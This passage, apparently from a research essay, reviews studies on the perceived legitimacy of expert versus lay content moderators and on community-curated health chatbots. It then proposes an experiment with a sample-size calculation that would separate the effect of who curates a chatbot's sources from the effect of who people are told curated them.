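Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed US Facebook users moderation decisions attributed to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants strongly preferred the experts, although the researchers had expected the jury's democratic character to win people over. In their written comments, 30% worried that jurors would impose their own views and 26% that the vetting wouldn't be rigorous enough. According to a policy brief on the study from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute,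 people considered the algorithm the most impartial of the four but still less legitimate than the experts.

A jury's design can affect how legitimate people think it is. *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,000 Americans about juries whose decision they disagreed with. Experts were again seen as more legitimate overall, but juries of ordinary people came close when they were larger, had relevant knowledge and discussed the case before deciding.

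People also tend to approve of decision-makers who agree with them. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation* describes an experiment with 607 TikTok users in Indonesia and Pakistan. Getting the outcome they wanted raised perceived legitimacy more consistently than the moderator's identity or the chance to contest the decision. A parents' board that asks only satisfied users about its legitimacy will get answers that are too favorable.

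These results are a reason not to assume that the public prefers community control. But the juries in Pan's study were random users, who may know nothing about the subject. A panel of mothers who have recovered from postpartum depression has relevant knowledge, much like the better juries in Martel's study. Queerbot's participants wanted control by people who shared their situation, which is a much stronger connection than sharing a social network. A project could therefore say what qualifies its reviewers and let them discuss cases, instead of relying on the word "community". Requiring qualifications can exclude people, so lived experience should count as one.

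### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have given the same chatbot one collection curated by the affected community and another curated by experts. *Exploring Community-Powered Conversational Agent for Health Knowledge Acquisition* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close. Its chatbot, CanAnswer, teaches people about colorectal cancer using 2,048 question-and-answer pairs that doctors had checked and 246 posts from a site where ordinary users share their experiences.

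In Yuan and colleagues' test with 24 people, those who used CanAnswer remembered more than those who browsed the two sites and used a language model. Participants and six medical experts valued the doctors' material for its professional answers and the personal posts for practical and emotional support, but they worried about the posts' credibility. Every CanAnswer user had both kinds of material, so the test doesn't show what either would have achieved alone. *Demo* (2025) presents a chatbot on long COVID, compares types of source documents, and finds preliminary support for using systematic reviews and expert guidance. It doesn't show whether patients would have chosen better sources.

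There is even less evidence on fairness. No study seems to have measured the gap in error rates between groups of users before and after a community takes over the curation. *Enhancing LGBTQ+ Inclusivity in an AI-Powered Sexual Health Chatbot* (Liem, Casline and colleagues, 2026) is about Roo, a chatbot run by the reproductive health organisation Planned Parenthood. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth*, 15 LGBTQ+ teenagers found that Roo had too little material for transgender users, a cold clinical tone and too few kinds of relationship. The developers used this feedback to change the chatbot.

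A project like this could measure its effect on fairness quite cheaply. Before the change, it would collect 200 real questions from transgender teenagers and 200 from other teenagers, and record the chatbot's answers. After the change, it would ask the same questions again using the same language model, since a model upgrade could improve the answers by itself. Reviewers would then mark all the answers without knowing which version produced them. The reviewers should include transgender people, because others might not notice when an answer is accurate but useless to a transgender teenager.

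### An experiment on curators and labels

An experiment on community curation has to separate two effects. Parents might choose better documents than clinicians, and people might trust a collection more because they hear that parents chose it. The design below, which nobody has run, independently varies who chooses the documents and who people are told chose them.

1. A panel of parents and a panel of clinicians each choose 200 documents on infant feeding from the same 1,000 candidates. Both panels have the same number of hours.
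2. The researchers load the two collections into identical chatbots and ask both the same 300 questions, which other parents wrote.
3. Clinicians and parents who weren't on the panels score the answers without knowing which collection produced them. They check accuracy and practical use separately, and count errors and refusals for each group of parents.
4. New participants read one right and one wrong answer from one of the chatbots, in random order, and say whether they would act on each. The researchers tell half of them that parents chose the sources and the other half that clinicians did, whichever is true.

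| | Told that parents chose | Told that clinicians chose |
|---|---|---|
| Parents' collection | 350 people | 350 people |
| Clinicians' collection | 350 people | 350 people |

Step 3 shows whether the curator affects answer quality. Comparing the two columns in step 4 shows the label's effect. If the parents' label raises acceptance of right answers from 60% to 70% and acceptance of wrong answers stays at 30%, the label helps people. If acceptance of both rises by ten points, the label only makes people more trusting.

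The group size comes from a standard formula. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no real difference, each group needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

For 60% and 70%, this is $7.84\times0.45/0.01\approx353$ people. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take about 1,470. Asking each person about more answers would reduce these numbers, but less than proportionally, because a trusting person tends to accept everything.

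With 350 people in each of the four groups, the researchers could compare any two groups. They would need about 700 in each to find out whether the parents' label works ten points better on the parents' own collection than on the clinicians'. Small communities need separate recruitment. If one parent in ten needs an interpreter, a random sample of 1,400 would include about 140 such parents, or 35 in each group, which is far too few to detect a ten-point change in how often they accept right answers.

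Half of the participants would receive a false label, and all of them would see a wrong answer about feeding a baby. The researchers should use invented cases, tell participants beforehand that some information may be false, and correct it before they leave. The researchers could avoid false labels by comparing a true label with no label, but then they couldn't test how people react to the parents' collection when it carries the clinicians' name.

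An hour-long chatbot session is also too short to test whether the community should control the rules, since the effects of binding votes and appeals might take months to appear. Researchers would have to randomise whole projects. They could give 20 counties the same starting collection and budget, with parents' boards making binding decisions in ten randomly chosen counties and only advising in the other ten. After a year, they could compare errors, refusals and upheld appeals. With so few counties, they could distinguish only a large difference from the ordinary variation between counties.
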